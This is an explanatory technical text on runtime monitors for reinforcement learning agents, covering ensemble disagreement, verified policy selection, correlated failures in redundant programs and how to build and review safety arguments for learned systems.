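If a benchmark labels every moment after a fault as positive, it measures how well a detector recognises unfamiliar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from finding unsafe predictions.

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) measured missed dangers and false alarms on a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The trained policy succeeded in 99 of 100 familiar episodes. The researchers then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes of each. They counted an episode as critical if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

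One of the three detectors tested measures the distance to the nearest training state, another predicts several future states with a recurrent network, and the third, PEDM, comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* by Haider, Roscher and colleagues. All three looked good when judged by how well they separated changed episodes from familiar ones, with average AUROCs of 0.89 or 0.90.

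The researchers then asked whether the alarms came in time. They replayed each critical episode and stopped the arm one step earlier on each attempt, until they found a moment at which stopping prevented the drop. An alarm counted as correct only if it came before the last such moment. On average, the arm had to stop between 10 and 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change. By this standard, the detectors caught only 52% to 65% of critical events on average, with false alarm rates of 81% to 85%. These are the results for PEDM, the best of the three:

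| Change | Critical events | Preventable by stopping | AUROC | Caught in time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Box moving by itself | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

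The moving-box episodes show that a high AUROC can be misleading. PEDM distinguished them from familiar episodes almost perfectly, but it caught only 29% of the critical events in time. Part of the reason is that the fallback, stopping the arm, could have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops, presumably because the box keeps moving whatever the arm does. The published percentages are consistent with counting all critical events, including those that no alarm could have prevented. If so, PEDM caught 20 of the 27 preventable drops, or 74%, but the other 41 drops would have happened however well the detector worked.

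The false alarm rates seem to be the share of drop-free episodes in which the detector raised an alarm. All of these episodes contained an unfamiliar change, so the alarms correctly detected novelty and were false only as warnings of danger. Haider and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection is overly sensitive and not very specific.

Based on the percentages in the table, PEDM would have reduced critical events from 198 to roughly 76 if every alarm that came in time had prevented the drop. It would also have stopped the arm in about three quarters of the 302 episodes in which nothing was going to fall.

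## What agreement between members can and cannot show

A runtime monitor uses disagreement between ensemble members as a warning. Some researchers instead treat agreement before deployment as evidence that a policy will cope with unfamiliar situations. Both uses assume that networks without the relevant experience will make different mistakes.

Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that correct decisions resemble each other, while a network can go wrong in many ways. They call this the "Karenina hypothesis", after the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*. If they are right, a team can train many networks, find the ones whose outputs stay close together under new conditions, and expect those to work. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) adds further tests and comparisons.

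### How to select policies that agree

The team trains networks with the same architecture but different random seeds and drops any that do badly in familiar conditions. It then specifies a range for every input, wide enough to include the new conditions. Call the set of all inputs in these ranges $\Psi$. For each pair of networks, the team calculates the pairwise disagreement threshold (PDT), the largest distance $d$ between their outputs anywhere in $\Psi$:

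$$\text{PDT}(N_1, N_2) = \min\{\alpha \ge 0 : d(N_1(x), N_2(x)) \le \alpha \text{ for all } x \in \Psi\}$$

Testing sample inputs can reveal a large disagreement but can't rule out a larger one elsewhere. Amir and colleagues therefore use Marabou, a verifier that can prove statements about every input in a range. They join the two networks into one and check whether any input in $\Psi$ makes the outputs differ by at least $\alpha$. Marabou either returns such an input or proves none exists.

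A binary search then finds the PDT. Suppose the outputs can differ by at most 16. If the verifier finds a difference of at least 8, the PDT lies between 8 and 16. If it next proves that no difference reaches 12, the PDT lies between 8 and 12. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to a width of about 0.016.

A network's disagreement score is the average of its PDTs with all the others. The procedure removes the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores and repeats. It stops after a set number of rounds or when the remaining scores are nearly identical.

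### Results on three tasks

Amir and colleagues tested the method on three reinforcement learning tasks. In Cartpole, the policy moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. In Mountain Car, it drives a car out of a valley. Aurora is a controller that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Each test began with 16 networks that did well in familiar conditions. The last row of the table is the probability that a random choice of the same size would also have contained only networks that coped:

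| | Cartpole | Mountain Car | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conditions | much longer platform | farther start, higher goal | far heavier congestion |
| Networks that coped | 5 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Networks the method kept | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Kept networks that failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of this by random choice | 1.8% | 18% | 6.3% |

Mountain Car alone is weak evidence, because most of its networks coped anyway. But random selection would succeed on all three tasks only about once in 5,000 tries, so agreement carried some information about which networks would cope.

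Cartpole is the most convincing case, because the 11 networks that failed were the majority. If they had all failed in the same way, they would have agreed with each other and the method would probably have kept them. Among the networks the method removed, the average PDT was 8.4 between pairs that failed and 4 between pairs that coped. For Aurora, the averages were 26.2 and 20.7, a smaller relative difference.

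The method also removed 13 of the 24 networks that coped, meaning that they earned a high average reward. Losing them matters little if a team needs only one policy. A bigger problem for a safety argument is that a policy can earn a high average reward and still sometimes take a dangerous action.

Verification is slow. The Aurora test took 24,000 queries, and 12 of them ran out of time. Amir and colleagues therefore tried three cheaper methods:

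- **Gradient search** starts from one input and changes it in whichever direction increases the disagreement. On Cartpole, it matched the verifier's PDT for 56 of the 120 pairs, found a smaller value for 61 and failed for three. With these values, the selection kept at least one bad network under all three removal rules that the researchers tried. On Aurora, a multi-step version matched the verifier for 104 pairs, and the selection went wrong under only one rule.
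- **Random sampling** of 1,000 inputs led to some bad selections on Mountain Car and in one of two Aurora tests.
- **Ensemble variance** was the closest to an uncertainty monitor. The researchers calculated it for all 560 possible groups of three Cartpole networks on 10,000 random inputs. The group with the lowest variance included a network that failed.

The last result is a reason not to select policies by their variance on sampled inputs. It covers one task and one way of measuring variance, and it doesn't test how well variance works as an alarm during operation.

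### What the verifier proves

When the verifier finds no input on which the members differ by $\alpha$ or more, it has proved a bound on their disagreement that no finite test could establish. The bound holds for every input in the range, regardless of how often each one occurs.

The proof doesn't show that the networks are correct. Two copies of the same faulty network have a PDT of zero because they always agree. Amir and colleagues say that their approach can't guarantee that the selected networks are correct or will generalise. The idea that agreement indicates correctness remains a hypothesis, supported by the results on these tasks.

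The bound also depends on how the team defines the distance between two networks. In Cartpole and Mountain Car, the sign of the output gives the direction of push. The researchers compared two networks only on inputs where both push in the same direction, found the largest difference for each direction, and used the smaller of those two differences as the distance. As printed, this formula ignores every input where one network pushes left and the other right, which seems to be the most serious kind of disagreement. A low PDT in these tasks therefore means only that, for at least one direction, the networks push about equally hard whenever they both push that way.

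The team must also know the range of inputs in advance. For Aurora, a networking expert has to translate congestion levels into bounds on the inputs. Defining a range of camera images that includes every unforeseen obstacle is much harder. The proof also compares outputs at a single step, so small differences could still add up to very different routes.

### When good policies disagree

Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single solution. With several good strategies, it can discard every safe policy. Suppose eight networks are steering a car towards a tree. Two turn 20 degrees left, two turn 20 degrees right, and four drive straight into it. Assume that networks with the same plan differ by at most one degree and that the tree is where the plans differ most. The scores are then

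$$\text{turning: } \frac{1 + 2\cdot 40 + 4 \cdot 20}{7} = 23 \qquad \text{straight: } \frac{3 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 20}{7} \approx 11.9.$$

The method keeps the networks that drive straight and crash, while removing those that turn. It favors driving straight partly because that action lies between the two safe choices, turning left and turning right.

An even split causes a different failure. If four networks turn left and four turn right, all eight score about 23.3. The method stops when scores are identical, so it keeps all eight even though they disagree strongly. Amir and colleagues suggest averaging the outputs of the remaining networks, which reduced the largest errors on an addition task. Here, the average would steer the car into the tree. A team should check that the remaining scores are low as well as similar.

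Ties are a bigger problem when actions are discrete, as in the gridworld. Suppose the distance is 0 if two networks choose the same move and 1 otherwise. Because the PDT records the worst case, one harmless tie anywhere on the grid can give a pair the maximum score. Two excellent policies could agree on 99% of squares and still score as far apart as two random ones. Comparing Q-values instead of moves would reduce this problem.

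### How shared errors defeat agreement

Suppose each of five ensemble members fails in 10% of cases. If the failures are independent, all five fail together with a probability of

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

or once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose that 2% of cases contain something that makes every member fail, such as a low trailer that they all mistake for open road. Each member can still have the same overall failure rate of 10%, but all five now fail together in at least 2% of cases, which is 2,000 times as often. Adding more members trained in the same way doesn't help, because the trailer fools them too.

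The effect on a monitor is just as large. Assume that the system follows the majority, that members who fail all make the same mistake, and that the monitor raises the alarm whenever even one member disagrees:

| | Independent failures | Shared cause in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is wrong | 0.86% of cases | 2.47% of cases |
| All five are wrong, so no alarm | 0.001% of cases | 2.00% of cases |
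| Share of wrong decisions that the monitor misses | 0.12% | 81% |

The invented risk budget for the delivery vehicle allowed the monitor to miss at most 2.5% of dangerous cases. In this example, the monitor would stay within that limit only if the shared cause occurred in no more than about one case in 5,000. Changing the alarm threshold cannot fix this, because the monitor already raises an alarm at the slightest disagreement.

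A monitor that compares the members' value estimates may do better than one that counts their votes for each action. In the highway study, the spread of values triggered the alarm for the stopped car even though the ensemble favoured the wrong action. This monitor cannot detect the error if the members also agree on the wrong value.

### Evidence from independently written programs

Software engineers once had similar hopes for N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voting system picks the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told the students not to discuss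 the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before they ran all 27 on the same million cases.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of them never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such cases if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

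Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. Programs from both universities shared failures, so attending the same university can't explain the pattern.

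Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other programs and doesn't mean that N-version programming never works. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they say the experiment tested one aspect of the technique, whether failures are statistically independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

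Redundancy still helped. Single programs failed 387 times per million on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have averaged fewer than one failure per million, so an engineer who relied on the independence formula would have overestimated the benefit of voting by a factor of several hundred.

These experiments concern programs, so their numbers don't carry over to reinforcement learning policies. The reason for the shared failures, that some parts of a task are harder for everyone, probably does carry over. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that AI-generated programs have no separate human teams behind them, so any diversity has to come from the choice of model, language and prompt. Policy ensembles often have even less variety,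 because their members usually share a reward function, a simulator, an architecture and a training algorithm, and differ only in their random initial weights and samples of experience.

### Measuring shared failures in a policy ensemble

A team can adapt Knight and Leveson's test to its own policies by running each member separately on the same set of test episodes. If member $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and failures are independent, the probability that two or more members fail in the same episode is

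$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i}(1-p_j).$$

The team multiplies the predicted probability that two or more members fail in the same episode by the number of episodes, then compares the result with the number of episodes in which this actually happened. It should compare whole episodes rather than steps, because policies that choose different actions soon reach different states.

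Counting how often two or more members fail together works well when failures are rare, as in the programming experiments, but can miss a shared cause when failures are common. In the five-member example, 1,000 episodes should contain about 81 with two or more failures if the failures are independent and about 75 if they have the shared cause. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. The number of episodes in which all five members fail distinguishes the two cases much better, because it should be almost zero if failures are independent and about 20 if they have the shared cause. A team should therefore count separately how often two, three, four and five members fail together.

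Even a good result can't justify multiplying the members' failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that all five members fail together less than once in 100,000 episodes, the team would need about 300,000 independent episodes without a joint failure, as many as it would need to show the same failure rate for a single policy. Butler and Finelli make a similar objection to N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that, at the reliability life-critical software needs, experiments can't justify the assumption that versions fail independently.

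### Why larger networks may disagree less

Ensemble members can also agree because each one is an average of several networks, which reduces the variation between members. Suppose the correct value in an unfamiliar state is 50, but trained networks estimate 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If each member averages 16 such networks, the standard deviation between members falls to 2.5, but their estimates are still about 20 too high.

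Kirsch proves in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that disagreement between groups of models vanishes as the groups grow. In an experiment, he divided 24 image classifiers into groups of increasing size. Disagreement between the groups on unfamiliar images shrank and became a slightly worse way to recognise those images. Disagreement also collapsed with random forests, which average many decision trees.

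Kirsch suspects that something similar happens inside a single wide network, whose many units may act like a hidden ensemble. He trained ensembles of ten networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them pictures of clothing. The table gives the average gap in disagreement between the clothing and the digits, measured by the between-member part of the entropy, and how well disagreement separates the two:

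| Width of each network | Gap in disagreement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (narrowest) | 0.188 | 0.824 |
| 4 | 0.169 | 0.840 |
| 8 | 0.144 | 0.842 |
| 32 | 0.099 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 0.100 | 0.848 |

The gap almost halved, but the AUROC rose slightly. On this task, the wider networks still ranked unfamiliar images above familiar ones, although the scores were smaller. As with a switch to BatchEnsemble, a monitor would need a new threshold, but it might then work as well as before. However, recalibration may not always be enough. Kirsch cites a study by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection became much worse for similar networks trained on colour photographs.

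Kirsch's proposed remedy is to extract several smaller networks from one large one. For the digits, he trained ten masks, each selecting some of a wide network's weights. The training rewarded masks that differed from each other while still classifying the digits correctly. The ten networks disagreed with each other almost as much as an ensemble of separately trained wide networks did. But they were worse than the original wide network at recognising that images were unfamiliar, when Kirsch scored both by the entropy of their predictions.

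In large pretrained image classifiers, Kirsch removed the step that averages over the whole image and treated the predictions for different regions as ensemble members. With the most regions, one family of networks generally had uncertainty estimates that better indicated which predictions were accurate, but its predicted probabilities were less reliable. He calls the results "mixed but promising" and says they don't prove that hidden ensembles cause the collapse.

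None of these experiments used reinforcement learning policies. Random prior functions might counteract the effect by keeping members' predictions different where they have no data, but Kirsch didn't test them. A team that moves to larger networks should at least measure disagreement again in familiar and unfamiliar situations before it treats closer agreement as progress.

Selecting policies for agreement could weaken a monitor in a similar way. If a team keeps the three networks that agree most and uses them as its monitoring ensemble, it has removed the members most likely to disagree. Keeping all the networks would preserve more disagreement, but the ones that generalise badly might cause more false alarms. As a compromise, the team could choose the policy with the PDT method and train a separate ensemble for the monitor. It would still have to test whether that ensemble fails in the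 same situations as the policy.

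## Writing the safety argument and looking for its weak points

A low rate of missed alarms doesn't show that a system is acceptably safe. Someone has to link the rate to a claim about harm, state what the link depends on, and let other people look for mistakes. Engineers often draw this safety argument as a diagram so reviewers can check it step by step.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a widely used way of drawing such diagrams. Its reference text is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which volunteers maintain. The main elements are:

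- A goal is a claim, such as "the monitor misses fewer than 0.3% of cases".
- A strategy explains how a goal follows from the smaller goals below it.
- A solution points to an item of evidence, such as a test report.
- Context gives the information a reader needs to interpret a goal, such as a description of the operating environment.
- An assumption is a statement that the writer deliberately leaves without support.
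- A justification gives the reason for a choice, such as why a strategy is suitable.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* advises writers to make each goal, assumption and justification a single unambiguous statement. "The monitor detects obstacles reliably and in time" breaks this rule because it makes two claims. A team could test whether the monitor detects obstacles reliably and leave the claim about timing unsupported. This matters because the robot-arm detectors recognised most changes but often raised the alarm too late.

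### The argument for the grid agent

Eilers and colleagues drew a partial GSN diagram for their gridworld agent, which they call simplified and incomplete. Its top claim is that the remaining risk of colliding with obstacles is sufficiently low. Their strategy is to identify what could cause errors in the learned function, then reduce the effects through measures in development and in operation, such as the monitor. With the details of their experiment filled in, the argument might read as follows:

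- Goal 1: The remaining risk that the agent hits an obstacle is sufficiently low.
- Context for Goal 1: The agent moves on a 10 by 10 grid with familiar obstacles and at most one unfamiliar one. "Sufficiently low" means that missed alarms stay below 0.3%.
- Strategy: Deal separately with errors that training can prevent and errors that remain in operation.
- Goal 2: The trained agent rarely hits familiar obstacles.
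- Goal 3: The monitor raises an alarm before nearly all moves that would hit an unfamiliar obstacle.
- Solution for Goal 3: The test with the agent and the obstacle in every position.
- Goal 4: After an alarm, the agent avoids the obstacle.
- Assumption for Goal 4: The agent takes another route that is free of obstacles.

Only Goal 3 is supported by a measured rate. Goal 2 has no numerical support because the paper gives no collision rate for familiar obstacles, and Goal 4 rests entirely on an assumption because nobody ran a fallback policy.

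### Two rounds of improvement

In the first round of Burton's loop, Eilers and colleagues added the vote-counting monitor because the agent hit the unfamiliar obstacle too often without a monitor. They then assumed a stricter limit of 0.3% for missed alarms. Vote counting exceeded this limit at 0.386%, while the subtraction met it at 0.245%.

They introduce this limit only as an example while discussing their results. In a real safety argument, the team should set the limit before testing so that it can't keep choosing limits its monitor happens to meet.

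Each round also needs fresh test cases. Suppose an inadequate monitor has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If a team tries ten such versions, each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If the team reuses the same cases, it can also fit its settings to them, so a pass is even weaker evidence that the monitor is adequate. The team could instead make its changes on one set of scenes and keep another for a single final test.

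Eilers and colleagues leave the remaining false alarms to a third round and describe them as slowing the agent down, but some fallbacks carry their own risk. If a vehicle's fallback caused an accident in one of every 50 unnecessary activations, the subtraction monitor's false alarm rate of 11.22% would add accidents in about 0.22% of cases, nearly as many as the monitor misses. The safety argument therefore needs a goal that limits false alarms, even if the delays are acceptable.

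### What could be wrong with the argument

A defeater is a specific reason why a step of the argument might be wrong. Eilers and colleagues look for defeaters in three kinds of assertion: that the context is right, that the evidence is sound, and that the conclusion follows from both. Their own examples are an incomplete description of the environment, wrong assumptions about perception, tests that miss unknown cases and an incomplete list of causes. The table adds others that the earlier evidence suggests:

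| Assertion | Possible defeater | Test that would remove or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The real environment contains things the description omits | Survey the site and compare recorded scenes with the description |
| Context | Perception misses or misplaces obstacles | Delete and move obstacles in the agent's input, then measure missed alarms again |
| Context | The agent still hits the obstacle after an alarm | Run the fallback after every alarm and count collisions |
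| Evidence | One unfamiliar obstacle doesn't represent others | Let people who didn't tune the monitor choose new kinds |
| Evidence | Another trained ensemble would do worse | Train several ensembles from new random weights and test each |
| Evidence | The team tuned the monitor on the test cases | Fix all settings, then test on new scenes |
| Evidence | The results come from a different version of the software | Compare digital fingerprints of the tested and installed files |
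| Inference | The list of causes is incomplete | Trace every test collision to a cause and check the list |
| Inference | The members share mistakes and agree on a dangerous move | Run each member separately and count joint failures |
| Inference | Alarms come too late | Replay each collision to find the last moment at which the fallback could prevent it |

Tracing collisions to their causes also affects how a team interprets the monitor's results. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues note that the reward function, the way the system encodes observations or poor generalisation can cause accidents. They want to separate these accidents from those caused by new obstacles before judging the monitor.

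A team can't remove every defeater by testing. For example, no survey can prove that nothing new will ever enter a warehouse, but a fence and a rule about what may go inside reduce the chance that something will.

Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, describes a method by Hawkins and co-workers for handling the doubts that remain. The team writing the safety argument also writes a confidence argument. For each doubtful step, the team gives reasons to accept the step, explains how it searched for doubts and shows that the remaining ones are acceptable. A doubt can be acceptable because evidence against the step is unlikely to exist or because the conclusion would hardly change if the doubt were correct.

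The fallback assumption shows how to check the second reason. The earlier calculation showed that total collisions stay within the 0.3% limit if the fallback fails after no more than about 1.4% of the alarms that should prevent a collision. The team therefore needs evidence that the failure rate is below that level, but doesn't need to prove that the fallback always works.

Version 3 of GSN gives writers more guidance on recording such doubts. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists confidence arguments and dialectic (argument and counterargument) among the areas of change.

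### Confidence from eliminating doubts

One way to judge confidence is to count the kinds of doubt the evidence has removed. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that support for a general rule grows with the number of relevant circumstances in which it holds, while repeating the same observation adds little.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned this into a ranking, illustrated with von Frisch's experiments on whether bees can distinguish colours. Von Frisch tested whether bees returned to sugar on blue cardboard, and varied properties such as smell and shape in case the bees were using those instead. In Cohen's system, researchers put such tests in a fixed order, each including the variations from all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passes the tests up to test $i$ of $n$ has a "Baconian probability" of $i|n$.

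Suppose a team agrees on four tests for monitors. The first varies an obstacle's position, the second also varies its shape, the third adds movement, and the fourth adds sensor faults. The published gridworld test would score 1 out of 4. Repeating it a million times wouldn't raise the score, because it still wouldn't show how the monitor handles a moving obstacle.

Cohen's grades are ranks, so a monitor at 2|4 has better support than one at 1|4, but not twice as much. Grades from different lists of tests can't be compared.

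Later safety researchers changed the meaning. In a method called eliminative argumentation, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein count how many of the identified defeaters a team has eliminated. If a team had eliminated four of the ten defeaters in the table, the result would be 4|10. Goodenough and colleagues advise readers to concentrate on the six that remain rather than on the fraction.

Counting makes progress visible, directs effort towards unexamined doubts and doesn't require anyone to invent a probability for an unknown kind of obstacle. But Graydon shows that the number can mislead, because defeaters differ greatly in importance. In his example, one defeater is that the team tested the wrong version of the software, and another is that a random memory error corrupted the test report while someone was writing it. Each counts as one doubt, although the first is far more serious.

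The count also depends on how people divide up their doubts. Graydon cites an example in which the same evidence could score 1|2 or 3|4, depending on how an analyst described gaps in test coverage. Duan and co-workers convert the counts into a probability distribution, in which 8|10 gives more confidence than 4|5. A team could then raise its confidence by splitting each defeater in two, without running another test.

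Eilers and colleagues cite Graydon's report when they introduce the counting of eliminated defeaters, but the report mostly criticizes that practice. In 2016, Graydon knew of no published study that showed the counts were useful or weighed their value against the harm from misreading them. The list of defeaters still seems worth keeping, but it would be unwise to approve a system because its score passed some level.

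### Confidence as a probability

The alternative is to express confidence as a probability. Grigorova and Maibaum's *On the Necessity of Evaluating Safety Evidence Weight* distinguishes a goal stated as a probability from the confidence that the goal is true. For example, a team might have 60% or 99% confidence in the goal "The monitor misses fewer than 0.3% of dangerous cases".

An example that Graydon takes from Goodenough's group shows how the two approaches differ. The goal is 99% statistical confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, which requires 4,603 random tests without a failure. The group's diagram divides the doubt about these tests in two, with one part eliminated by a run of 4,100 tests and the other by an additional 503. If the team has completed only the first run, without a failure, it has eliminated one of two doubts by count, but its statistical confidence is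 already 98.3%, and the remaining tests would add less than one percentage point.

Probabilities can also change while a system operates. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) calculated the probability that a simulated unmanned aircraft was within 2 metres of the runway centreline while taxiing. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position from a wing-mounted camera, and a conventional controller steered.

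Their model divides the width of the runway into nine ranges and keeps a probability for each. At every time step, it updates these probabilities using the previous position, the network's estimates and the current image. The confidence is the sum of the probabilities for the seven ranges within 2 metres of the centreline. The model also has a variable for whether the image is unlike the training data. If it is, the model no longer treats the image as reliable evidence of the aircraft's position. The system could slow down or stop if the confidence fell too far.

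This probability is more useful to a running system than a list of doubts, and an engineer can compare it directly with a requirement. It also makes the monitor's warning part of a claim about the whole vehicle, which ensemble disagreement alone does not do. But its accuracy depends on the model used to calculate it. Asaadi and colleagues exclude obstacles on the runway, which they treat as a separate safety concern, so the probability could be close to 1 while the aircraft taxied towards a parked truck. They also built the model from simulated data collected in the same environments that the network's developers used, though the samples were different.

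More tests of the same kind reduce the effect of chance on the measured miss rate, while new kinds of test show whether that rate holds elsewhere, so neither can replace the other. Alongside the miss rates for each kind of obstacle, a team could list the kinds and conditions it hasn't tested. Combining everything into one number would hide the difference between cases the team tested with good results and cases it never tested.

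### Is the monitor an external observer?

Eilers and colleagues make the ambitious claim that their monitor can act as an external observer and indicate ontological uncertainty, which they define as being unaware that one's knowledge of the system is incomplete. They say that resolving it takes an external perspective. For example, warehouse designers who don't know how often aisles will be blocked have an ordinary uncertainty that they can study, but if it never occurs to them that drones might land in the aisles, their uncertainty is ontological.

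This kind of uncertainty is hard to avoid outside a closed site. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that nobody can fully specify an open environment, and that it can change after the design is finished.

The monitor runs outside the learned component and can overrule its decision, but its information is much less independent, because the votes it counts come from the same members that choose the action. If the members' shared encoding of the grid leaves out some objects, those objects won't change any of the votes.

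The monitor and the policy can reasonably share training data, because the monitor is supposed to show what the policy hasn't learned and so needs the same gaps in its training. If the monitoring members had trained with fallen lamp posts and the policy hadn't, they could agree beside a fallen lamp post even though the policy hadn't learned what to do there. But shared gaps can also lead to shared mistakes.

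The subtraction weakens the claim further because someone has to specify which object is unfamiliar, which plain vote counting doesn't require. The version that meets the 0.3% limit therefore depends more on someone having already recognised the problem.

For a fairer test, a separate team could choose the obstacles and other changes, keep them secret from the developers and score the monitor once, much as AMLAS-RL withholds its verification plan from developers. This would come closer to real surprise, although the team could still include only changes it had thought of.

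Other kinds of monitor have less in common with the policy. A novelty detector, such as the one in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learns from the training inputs but doesn't depend on the agents' decisions. A simple distance sensor that triggers the brakes depends on neither the training data nor the reward. It can stop a slow vehicle before it hits something that all the ensemble members fail to respond to, though it can't detect whether a situation is unfamiliar. A safety argument that includes both monitors would be stronger than one that relies on the ensemble to monitor itself.

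An alarm doesn't resolve ontological uncertainty either. If a drone in the aisle triggers an alarm, the vehicle may stop, but the designers won't know that drones can appear there until someone reviews the recording and adds them to the description of the environment.

### Standards and regulation

Traditional safety engineering for electronic systems concentrates on faults, such as a broken part or a software bug, but an unfamiliar obstacle can cause a collision even when every part works as designed. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues cite work that finds ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a poor fit for machine learning for related reasons, and ISO 21448 a better one. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" and had its first full edition in 2022. ISO added a specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024.

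Other standards, including UL 4600 and the German VDE-AR-E 2842-61, treat structured assurance cases as a core concept for certification, according to Adler (2020) in *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments*. Adler adds that it was still unclear how to certify that an autonomous system will always understand its situation well enough to manage every risk. An uncertainty monitor addresses part of that problem, but a certifier would still need evidence that the monitor works.

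In 2020, Asaadi and colleagues saw a growing consensus in aviation that developers should use assurance cases for systems with learned components, though the rules were still under development. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (2025), Wolny, Vock and colleagues call for more systematic risk assessment for industrial machinery.

Rueß and Burton see a deeper conflict, because certification has traditionally required a correct and complete specification before operation begins, while a team adds an uncertainty monitor because its specification may be incomplete. The team should therefore agree early with the certifier on which editions of the standards apply, what miss rate is acceptable and how to handle discoveries after release, since drawing the argument in the right notation doesn't settle these questions.

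### Safety arguments for newer AI systems

Recent work tries to adapt safety arguments to AI systems that change more than a fixed grid agent does. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer reusable templates built from claims, arguments and evidence, mainly for generative and agentic AI. They identify three features that traditional safety arguments handle poorly:

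- Developers discover some abilities and failures only after training.
- Evaluators often lack a known correct answer, so they compare the system with an existing one instead.
- An outside supplier may update the underlying model without the system owner's control.

If a warehouse robot uses a supplier's vision-language-action model, an update from the supplier could change how the robot moves and how much the model's samples or altered copies disagree. That would invalidate both the test results and the alarm threshold. The gridworld policy avoids this problem if its owners freeze it after training.

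The templates also help to classify what the gridworld evidence supports. Lee and colleagues distinguish types of argument that include comparative and risk-based ones. The finding that fewer collisions are missed with the monitor than without it supports a comparative argument. Goal 1 needs a risk-based argument, because a monitor can be much better than none and still not be good enough. A risk-based argument requires a justified limit and an estimate of how often dangerous situations occur.

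Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a government system that evaluates tenders, where errors don't cause collisions within seconds. Their templates could help a robotics team organise its claims, but they aren't evidence that the resulting argument would hold for a moving machine.

### Keeping the argument valid in operation

A team can write a sound argument that becomes wrong after release, because the environment, the hardware or the policy changes. The log has to contain enough information to detect this. For a monitor that compares members, the useful records are:

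- the observation, the votes or values of every member, the uncertainty score and the chosen action
- the versions of the policy, the monitor and the alarm threshold
- for a subtraction monitor, the object it replaced, the replacement and both sets of votes
- what the fallback did after each alarm, how long it took and whether it worked
- collisions, near misses and human interventions, whether or not there was an alarm

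Near misses without an alarm are the most important records and the easiest to lose. If the system saves data only when the monitor raises an alarm, the log can't contain missed alarms. Another device, such as a bump sensor or a separate distance sensor, has to trigger the recording. Reviewers should also look at a random sample of uneventful periods, since a shared blind spot may leave no other trace.

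A person should classify each alarm as a harmless tie, an unfamiliar situation that the policy would have handled, or a real danger. The team then adds any new objects to the description of the environment and the next round of tests. If the team also adds them to the training data, the policy and ensemble change, so it needs to set the threshold and measure the rates again.

The logs can also show that an assumption was wrong. In the invented risk budget for the delivery vehicle, 1% of missions were assumed to involve an unfamiliar obstacle, and the monitor could miss 2.5% of dangerous cases if the fallback was perfect. If the first 1,000 missions contain 30 unfamiliar obstacles instead of the expected 10, that limit falls to about 0.8%. A monitor that met its requirement at release could then fail it, even though the monitor itself is unchanged.

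Both rises and falls in the alarm rate are worth reviewing. A rise may mean the environment has changed or a sensor is failing. A fall could be good news, but it could also mean an update has made the ensemble members agree more without making them more accurate.

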